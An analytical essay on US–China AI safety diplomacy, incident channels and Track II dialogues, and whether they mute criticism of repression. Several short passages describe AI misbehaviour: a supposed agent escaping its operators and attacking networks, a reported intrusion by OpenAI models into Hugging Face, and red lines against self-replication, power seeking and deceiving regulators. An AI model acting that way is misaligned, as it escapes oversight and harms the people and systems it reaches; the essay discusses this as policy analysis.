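# US–China cooperation on AI safety and mutual silence about repression

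## The question, and what each government is accused of

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence, and since May 2024 their governments have held official talks about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. For example, people might lose control of a system, use it to build weapons, or start a war by accident because of it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a direct channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. The lines on AI cover risks, benefits and incidents, and do not mention political prisoners.

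Hotline agreements do not usually mention prisoners, so that omission alone means little. But both governments face serious accusations over how they treat people in their power, and each has at times been among the other's loudest critics. The question is whether warning each other of AI accidents helps explain why neither government mentions the other's prisoners.

Repression here means a government's use of surveillance, censorship, detention or violence to stop people from opposing it or exercising basic rights. A foreign government contests repression when it makes repression harder to carry out or more damaging to the government responsible. Public criticism is the easiest way to do this, but sanctions, trade bans, asylum, broadcasts into the country and the prosecution of agents who harass exiles also count. The definition is broad because a government can stop criticizing repression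 in speeches and still enforce a trade ban. The usual objection to all these measures is non-interference, the principle that states should not intervene in one another's internal affairs.

Mutual silence means that neither government contests the other's repression, whatever the reason. It could extend to client states, weaker countries whose governments depend on a great power for arms, money, technology or protection. Diplomats distinguish Track I talks, between governments, from Track II talks, between private experts who may report back to their governments. Only officials can trade away a sanction, though a scientist in a Track II meeting can choose to avoid a subject.

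### Three routes to silence

In an explicit exchange, one government drops or delays a human rights measure in return for something specified. The evidence would be documents or a credible witness showing that a measure was ready and that an official stopped it, giving the deal as the reason. Timing alone would not be enough, because governments shelve measures for many reasons and some shelved measure will fall near almost any summit.

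A tacit bargain leaves no such record, because each side keeps quiet in the unstated expectation that the other would retaliate. Evidence of one could be a government that keeps criticising third countries for comparable abuses while sparing its partner, or criticism that falls before meetings and recovers after them. The strongest evidence would come from what happened when one side broke the silence. If Congress passed a sanctions law and Beijing cancelled a round of AI talks in response, officials in both capitals would learn that criticism can disrupt the talks.

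Shared indifference requires no bargain, because neither government wants to criticise the other. The sign of it is silence about repression in every country, especially silence that began before the cooperation did. There is already some evidence of this on the American side. In its *World Report 2026*, Human Rights Watch describes a sharp turn away from human rights in US diplomacy. The Trump administration ended nearly all foreign aid and left the UN Human Rights Council, and neither step was a favour to Beijing in particular. Human Rights Watch also observes that other governments hold back for fear of antagonising the United States and China, which is closer to how a tacit bargain would work.

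If indifference explains the silence, breaking off the AI talks would not bring the criticism back. But if the silence is part of a bargain, the talks do harm that their supporters ought to take into account, and the choice between linkage and separation matters. Linkage makes progress on one issue depend on conduct in another, while separation keeps the two in different channels so that a quarrel over one does not stop the other. Both explanations can be true at once, because a government that puts little value on a human rights measure will give it up for little in return. Proof of an explicit exchange would therefore not rule out indifference.

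### China: Xinjiang, censorship and critics abroad

The gravest accusations against Beijing concern Xinjiang, the far-western region home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In 2014, after riots and violent attacks, the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign there against terrorism and what it calls religious extremism. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), published its assessment of the campaign on 31 August 2022. It concluded that the authorities had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, in what they called Vocational Education and Training Centres. It added that the extent of this detention "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

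OHCHR drew on Chinese laws and statistics, satellite images, leaked police files (never as the only source for a finding) and 40 long interviews. Twenty-six of the interviewees said they had been held or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang. Two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, including beatings with electric batons while strapped into a "tiger chair", which holds a person by the hands and feet. The 26 accounts show a pattern, because they came from eight different parts of the region and agreed with one another. They are too few to show how common such treatment was, and OHCHR said it could not establish the exact extent of the abuses. Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* gives a figure of up to 1.8 million detainees, which comes from rights groups, researchers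 and journalists. The broadcaster was started with US government money.

Surveillance helped police identify people to detain. OHCHR describes cameras with facial recognition, iris scans, checkpoints and police access to people's phones and financial histories. Documents that appear to be official describe a police database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data on individuals and flags some of them for possible detention. It could flag someone just for downloading Islamic religious material or having contact with people abroad.

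The same policies include censorship. Official lists of the signs of "extremism" included teaching scripture over the internet and using virtual private networks, which people use to get round blocked websites. The pressure also extends beyond China. Two-thirds of all the interviewees reported intimidation or reprisals, mostly threatening calls and messages after they or others had spoken out, and some said that relatives in Xinjiang had suffered for it. OHCHR also had credible information that several countries had forcibly returned Uyghurs to China or put them at risk of return.

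Beijing rejects nearly all of this. It has described the centres as vocational training for people who had committed "minor offences" and said that trainees' rights were fully respected. It also says its policies have prevented any terrorist incident in Xinjiang since 2016. In April 2021 officials responded to a database in which exiles list missing relatives. They said 1,342 of the 12,050 names were invented. Of the 10,708 real people, they said, 6,962 were living normal lives, 3,244 (about three in ten) had criminal convictions, 238 had died and 264 were overseas. The officials did not release the names of those convicted or the judgments against them.

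China's Foreign Ministry spokesman called the UN assessment "a patchwork of false information" that served Western efforts to contain China, the journalists' consortium ICIJ reported. A government that sees criticism as containment has a reason to retaliate against it, and a tacit bargain of silence depends on the expectation of retaliation. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the UN office's spokesperson stood by the assessment in August 2023, and that the High Commissioner urged Beijing in March 2024 to carry out its recommendations.

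### The United States: raids, troops and the Anthropic dispute

Before Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Trump, Xi Attacks on Rights a Challenge for APEC Summit* accused Beijing of crimes against humanity, and Washington of abusive immigration raids, deportations without due process, deploying the National Guard in American cities and threatening institutions that criticise the president. The *World Report 2026* also accuses Washington of deporting people to third countries where they may face torture, and of defying court orders. The Trump administration says the raids enforce immigration law and the deployments are a response to crime.

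None of those charges depends on AI. The dispute over AI began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the military's classified networks, and it wanted to keep its limits on their use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In late February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new terms, and it refused.

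*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) explained why the company would not rely on the law alone. The government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody could have read them all. AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for everyone at once. An agency could use such records to find out who had attended a protest or where a migrant was living.

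The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted Claude "for all lawful purposes", which Parnell did not describe in detail. His assurance does not fully address Amodei's worry, which was about surveillance the law still permits. If bulk analysis of purchased data is lawful, a contract for all lawful uses allows it, whatever the present leadership intends.

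Even Anthropic's limit on surveillance left some people out. Amodei wrote of "mass domestic surveillance", while the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), describes the contractual ban as covering "mass surveillance of Americans". The first wording covers a migrant living in Texas, but the second may not. Neither covers people abroad, and Amodei expressly supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

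On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will likely rehear the case.

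The two records differ in scale and in kind. The Anthropic case concerns a power that the government declined to give up by contract, and nothing in it shows that the Pentagon has used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The company could refuse in public, sue, and win in one court, whereas OHCHR found no independent body that a person sent to a Xinjiang centre could appeal to. These differences don't refute the charges against the United States, and the right to sue protects a deportee less when the government ignores the court's order.

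### Why AI raises the stakes

Foreign pressure works, where it does, by making repression harder to sustain, but AI may be making it easier. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this using Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. They matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. They measured unrest using 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. The events include protests as well as public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott.

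They first showed that unrest leads police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places with the most AI may also have the most unrest, even if the AI reduces it.

The economists got round the problem with the weather. People gather more readily in some conditions than in others, and an algorithm picked out, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, those that best predicted local unrest, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The economists could then ask whether the same protest-prone weather produced less unrest where the police already owned more AI. In their basic estimate, with everything in standard deviations:

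effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × (police stock of AI)

A prefecture with an average stock of AI has a value of zero in the bracket, so the weather has its full effect of 0.918. One standard deviation more AI reduces that effect by about a quarter, to 0.691. This means that the conditions that usually bring people out bring out fewer of them, not that there are a quarter fewer protests overall. Where the police had bought surveillance cameras together with the AI, the effect fell by at least half.

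The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level with the full set of controls. Weather is random but AI purchases are not, and a well-run prefecture might both buy more technology and have calmer streets. To check for this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no comparable effect. They also say they do not credit AI with most of China's political stability. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is least informative about the region where the accusations are gravest. The data also end in 2020, before police anywhere could use a language model to read a whole city's messages.

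The same purchases also strengthened the industry. Firms that won a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, some of it for commercial customers, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Tools that Chinese police paid for can therefore end up with police in other countries, including client states.

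## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI, and none of it is a treaty. They have issued a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue, promised each other a line for warning of accidents, and reached an understanding about military decisions that so far only American officials have described in any detail. Most of this came out of summits where tariffs, Taiwan and narcotics also took up time, so this section notes who attended each one and what they refused to negotiate.

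### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The first session took another six months to arrange. Around the time of the Woodside meeting, as part of a deal on narcotics, Washington removed a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List, which names foreign bodies to which American exports need a licence.

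American and Chinese officials met behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, lists the participants. Yang Tao, head of the ministry's North America department, chaired for China. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council chaired for the United States. Yang brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration, which polices the Chinese internet. The Americans brought officials from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, and neither side's list includes a defence ministry.

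Each side used the Geneva meeting to complain. Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, said the Americans had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that she did not specify the misuse, and mentions both China's digital surveillance and American lawmakers' fears of faked videos. If Watson meant surveillance, an American official contested repression within the AI talks themselves. But she could just as easily have meant disinformation or hacking, and such a vague complaint does China little harm.

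At the Geneva talks, Beijing's delegation objected to American restrictions on chips. Since 2022 Washington had restricted sales to China of the advanced processors used to train and run AI. Geopolitechs translates the objection as one to American "restrictions and pressure". The official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which appears on the Chinese government's website, has "restrictions and repression", with "repression" referring to US treatment of Chinese technology.

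The meeting produced no agreement. Both sides acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and said they would carry out what their presidents had agreed in San Francisco. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Keaten and Chan note that this could sideline the United States.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima on 16 November 2024, about nine weeks before Biden left office. According to the White House readout that day, both presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in the paragraph on AI, next to a reference to each country's support for the other's UN resolution on AI. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's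 national security adviser, told reporters the statement was an important first step for two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

If software could launch nuclear missiles on its own, a false alarm from a radar or satellite could start a nuclear war before anyone had time to question it. The Lima wording rules this out, at least as declared policy. It still allows an AI system to interpret the radar data, estimate the odds that an attack is real and recommend a response. A president with six minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation, and the decision would still meet the statement's requirement of human control.

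In a second sentence, on military AI in general, the leaders stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". Since no government would admit to doing otherwise, this wording does not commit either side to any specific action.

Xi and Biden also discussed export controls in Lima but reached no agreement. In his opening remarks, Xi said that "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's own phrase for tight controls on a narrow set of technologies, was no policy for a major country. Biden replied that he would keep preventing advanced American technology from being used against the security of the United States and its partners, and Sullivan said that Biden's team was urging the next administration to keep the controls. When officials describe chip controls as off the table, they mean that Washington will not bargain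 over them, though Beijing still raises them. Biden also raised human rights at the meeting, in general terms.

### The gap in 2025 and the Beijing summit

There is no public record of a second round of the Geneva dialogue. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by the spring the two countries were in a trade war. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford University, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes the result as a pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation, above all American controls on semiconductors and Chinese controls on rare earths, the metals that much of modern electronics depends on. His account of this truce over supplies does not mention AI safety.

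The American retreat from human rights diplomacy that Human Rights Watch describes was well under way in 2025, when Washington had no working AI dialogue with Beijing to protect. From October, it did have a trade truce to protect. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI talks for any American silence about repression.

AI returned to the agenda at Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities that the company had made available to a limited group of users. Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the same forum that Beijing at first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Officials then began to worry that American firms would build powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving its telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. In her view,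 this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalation after cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

A government that wants a warning system for its own protection is in a weaker position to demand concessions, such as silence about repression, in return for joining it, and its threats to walk out are less believable. But this is true of Washington as well as Beijing, and neither government knows exactly how much the other wants the talks.

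The specialists in DigiChina's forum describe a protocol that was under discussion in Beijing but that the leaders did not conclude. The visit did not settle the dispute over chips either. The Trump administration had by then approved sales to Chinese firms of the H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-range chip from the American company Nvidia, but Beijing held up the purchases. Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials feared dependence on an American supplier.

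### New York, Washington and the incident channel

The next talks took place on Sunday 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. The bank lent the rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer led the US side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the Chinese side (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

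Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Earlier in the month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported a longer American list, which included AI-directed cyberattacks, the misuse of autonomous systems, and a request that laboratories in both countries share information about threats. How much of that list Bessent raised is not public. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

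Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, but said nothing about the American proposal. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, placed the exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues. A few days later, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China's commerce ministry said the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI. The ministry apparently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva, perhaps because a different ministry ran them under a different American president.

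The change in personnel matters more than the change in numbering, because officials who handle several issues can trade one against another. Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, but in New York the people discussing AI accidents were the same people who negotiate over tariffs and rare earths. This makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from other issues, though Greer's refusal to discuss chips shows that a negotiator can still exclude a subject if the government at home cares enough about it. Nothing in the accounts of the New York talks suggests that a human rights measure was under negotiation.

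Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. On the morning of their White House talks, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same view. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI development must always be under human control. The outcome was closer to Bessent's proposal than to Trump's post.

The American record is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its AI provisions, which establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and provide for another exchange "by November 2026" and a channel between the two governments for "SI incidents". The Chinese record, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables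 and understandings* (2026), lists the same measures seventh, but dates the next exchange "in November 2026". It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

The two texts use different terms for the subject of the dialogue. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. Trump applies it to the whole technology because, in his view, the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change, but Xinhua's list continued to use "AI". Read literally, the American text would limit the channel to accidents with machines cleverer than people, which is surely not what Bessent intended.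 The difference may never matter, but an official could use it to avoid reporting something.

### Shenzhen and the plans for Miami

Bessent explained the purpose of the new dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report of the speech, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems", but added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging testing methods would go well beyond a hotline, since it would give each side technical knowledge from the other.

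Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit that China was hosting. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least some minimal guardrails. They did not discuss what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

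Bessent gave more specifics the next day, telling the business channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the interview, also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks and attacks its own target in a border skirmish would break the first version of the promise but not the second, unless the skirmish was a major operation.

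Either version covers more than Lima, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But both are weaker in one respect, because Lima requires human *control* of a decision and Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*. That word would cover even an officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds without reading it.

Beijing has not described the agreement in Bessent's terms. In Xinhua's official readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep it always under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. His wording is broad enough to include what Bessent reported, so the readout doesn't contradict him. In a dispute, though, Washington would have to rely on a television interview to support Bessent's more specific account. Nine days after the summit,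 Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Nuclear arms came up separately in Shenzhen, when Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin for more than an hour. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting might prove to be a turning point or a quickly forgotten photo opportunity. Russia is not a party to the Lima statement, so a three-way version would add Russia's commitment to those of Washington and Beijing.

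It is unclear whether experts held the round of talks that both governments had promised for November. Neither Xinhua's readout nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions one. Yonhap had taken the promise in September to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may believe the summit fulfilled the promise. If so, the dialogue's first exchange since its founding was a conversation between the two presidents, who did not define their terms.

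Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Reuters lists the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce as business for that meeting. It does not list AI, though the leaders could still raise it.

### Verification, thresholds and staff

Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding gives the two governments a way to check each other's compliance. Verification would be difficult even with good will. Satellites can count missile silos, but whether a person or a program makes the final decision depends on software and procedures inside each country's most secret systems. An inspector with enough access to confirm who decides would also learn how to attack the system.

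The incident channel depends less on verification, because a warning can be useful even to a government that distrusts the sender. If an American AI agent escaped its operators and began damaging Chinese networks, Washington would have its own reasons to say quickly that this was an accident. Beijing could then compare the message with what its engineers were seeing.

The channel needs a rule for when to use it. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. For example, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open model from China.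 The published terms do not make clear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing, or how soon. Under Bessent's original proposal, an incident would have qualified if it amounted to a national security event, and each government would presumably have judged that for itself. Both have reasons to judge it narrowly, since reporting a serious accident also shows a rival what a system can do and how its safeguards failed.

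The announcements also don't specify which office on each side will run the line or who must answer it. The planned military memorandum could make these responsibilities clearer or more confused. An accident with an autonomous weapon might fall under the AI channel, the military channel or both, and deciding which in advance would help in the first hour of a crisis.

On 23 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system and left verification for later, if they come to it at all. If they had insisted on inspections first, they might still have no channel. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump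 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the September steps mattered because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

Vagueness is a drawback for anyone worried about a tacit bargain, because either government could stop replying to messages or postpone the next round indefinitely without breaking any written term. That makes the channel easy to withhold as punishment for criticism.

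### Chip controls before Shenzhen

The two countries are still competing despite these agreements. On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new curbs cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent the computing power they could not buy. Bessent said after the summit that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that few orders had come in because the Chinese were trying to build their own. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

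Beijing competes with Washington through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety must not become an excuse for denying countries technology.

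According to Roytburg, looser chip controls had been among Xi's main requests in Washington that same month, so the November curbs came when Beijing cared about the issue and was sure to notice. Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety. This is evidence against the idea that AI talks are so delicate that Washington must avoid giving any offence while they last.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. China was hosting leaders from around the Pacific that week and could not easily have snubbed one of them at three days' notice. It may still retaliate, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to test the détente. The Trump administration was also prepared to accept some friction over chip controls because it thinks they serve American security. A sanction over Xinjiang would need a sponsor in Washington who felt as strongly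 about it.

The two kinds of measure overlap, however. NHPR's report from Lima lists surveillance among the uses of the technology that the Biden-era controls restricted. To the extent that those controls still keep useful equipment from the Chinese police, they make repression harder, whatever their purpose. Greer protected them by refusing to negotiate over chips in New York.

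## What the scientists' dialogues do and what they leave out

Private experts from the United States and China had been discussing AI for more than four years when officials from the two countries first met to discuss it in May 2024. Most of these experts are scientists, former officials or retired officers. R. David Edelman of MIT, who has taken part for seven years, thinks the talks are useful because the participants have no official standing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he explained that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome.

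The published results of the main Track II dialogues hardly mention repression, although these dialogues ought to be a good place to raise awkward subjects. An official who raises Xinjiang may upset a negotiation over tariffs, a risk professors don't run because they don't negotiate tariffs.

### How the talks work

One of these dialogues is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, traced it to a conference in July 2019, where Brookings approached the centre's chair, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The first round took place that October, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance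 of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, have funded the dialogue.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, led the American team. Xiao described a Chinese pool of nearly 30 experts who meet among themselves between rounds, though not all of them attend every round. In their accounts, the participants do not explain how either institute picks people or what permission the Chinese members need. Staff at Chinese state universities generally need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work. The authorities can therefore keep someone away without explanation, and an organiser who wants another round has a reason not to invite a known critic of Beijing.

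The teams kept their first three rounds confidential until December 2020. Before the early meetings, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained that each side has a reason to neglect its own safeguards and rush ahead if it thinks the other does not understand the dangers. Memos showing that the other side does understand them weaken that reason.

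Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell which country was at fault. For example, an AI-enabled weapon makes a mistake and the fighting escalates. When the experts met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. They also compiled a glossary that compares the two governments' definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" without forcing a common one.

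The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) aim to produce public statements. Four computer scientists convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, organised that meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has since run meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, each with at least one partner.

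IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes how the dialogues work. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants spent the first day discussing research and regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic. In Venice that September, the scientists presented their text to a group of policymakers. Because a consensus statement needs its signatories' agreement, a few reluctant participants can keep a sentence out.

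Some signatories already advise the Chinese state. Wei Kai, who signed the Shanghai statement in 2025, directs the AI institute of a state-affiliated academy that helps set China's technical standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, Beijing's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, to Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophic risks. Carnegie sees this as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread into a very different political system.

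Staff from AI companies have also met Chinese experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere sent staff to meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation body that works mainly on the Middle East, convened the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and the big Chinese AI companies did not attend. Officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the talks.

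The companies and their Chinese counterparts published no joint statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether surveillance came up. The newspaper reported a plan for later talks on aligning AI systems with the laws, norms and values of each society. Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so an agreement to respect each society's laws would come close to an agreement not to question censorship.

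### The dialogue and the Lima statement

Kahl said in January 2025 that human control of nuclear launch decisions had been a point of agreement in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the presidents' decision, though Brookings has an obvious interest in taking that credit.

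The dates do fit. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen 2020) reports that after the first three rounds, the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should follow international law and stay under appropriate human oversight or control. It does not report a separate principle about nuclear weapons. By the spring of 2024, more than six months before Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* had reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

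So Chinese experts had accepted the idea before Xi did. They may have helped persuade their government, but they may also have known that it was moving toward the same position and felt free to agree. Neither Kahl nor his colleagues identified a memo or an official that carried the wording from the dialogue to the presidents.

Washington had also been asking for such a commitment directly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" in nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar pledge. Those requests could have produced the Lima sentence without the dialogue. The dialogue may have made it easier for Beijing to trust that the proposal was not a trick, but that would be a smaller contribution and is harder to prove.

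The official talks in Geneva are a reason not to overestimate the dialogue's influence. Hass, who has helped lead the dialogue for Brookings, called the Geneva talks "shambolic" and said the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. More than four years of unofficial talks had not prevented this mismatch. Still, if experts can sometimes give officials usable language on nuclear weapons, it matters that they have not drafted any on surveillance.

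### What the statements cover

At Ditchley the scientists warned that AI could spread convincing misinformation, help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction and escape human control. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the text. The signatories added that even AI systems that do what their designers want could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". They did not say which institutions they meant, and the phrase could cover a secret police force as well as a supreme court.

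In Beijing, 24 experts agreed on five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication or improvement:** an AI system should not copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** it should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** it should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
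- **Cyberattacks:** it should not be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own.
- **Deception:** it should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The police database in Xinjiang, which can flag a person for downloading religious material, crosses none of these lines as long as the police stay in charge of it. The line on power seeking covers only power that a machine takes for itself, not power that a government gains by using one. The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it, so they could add surveillance later.

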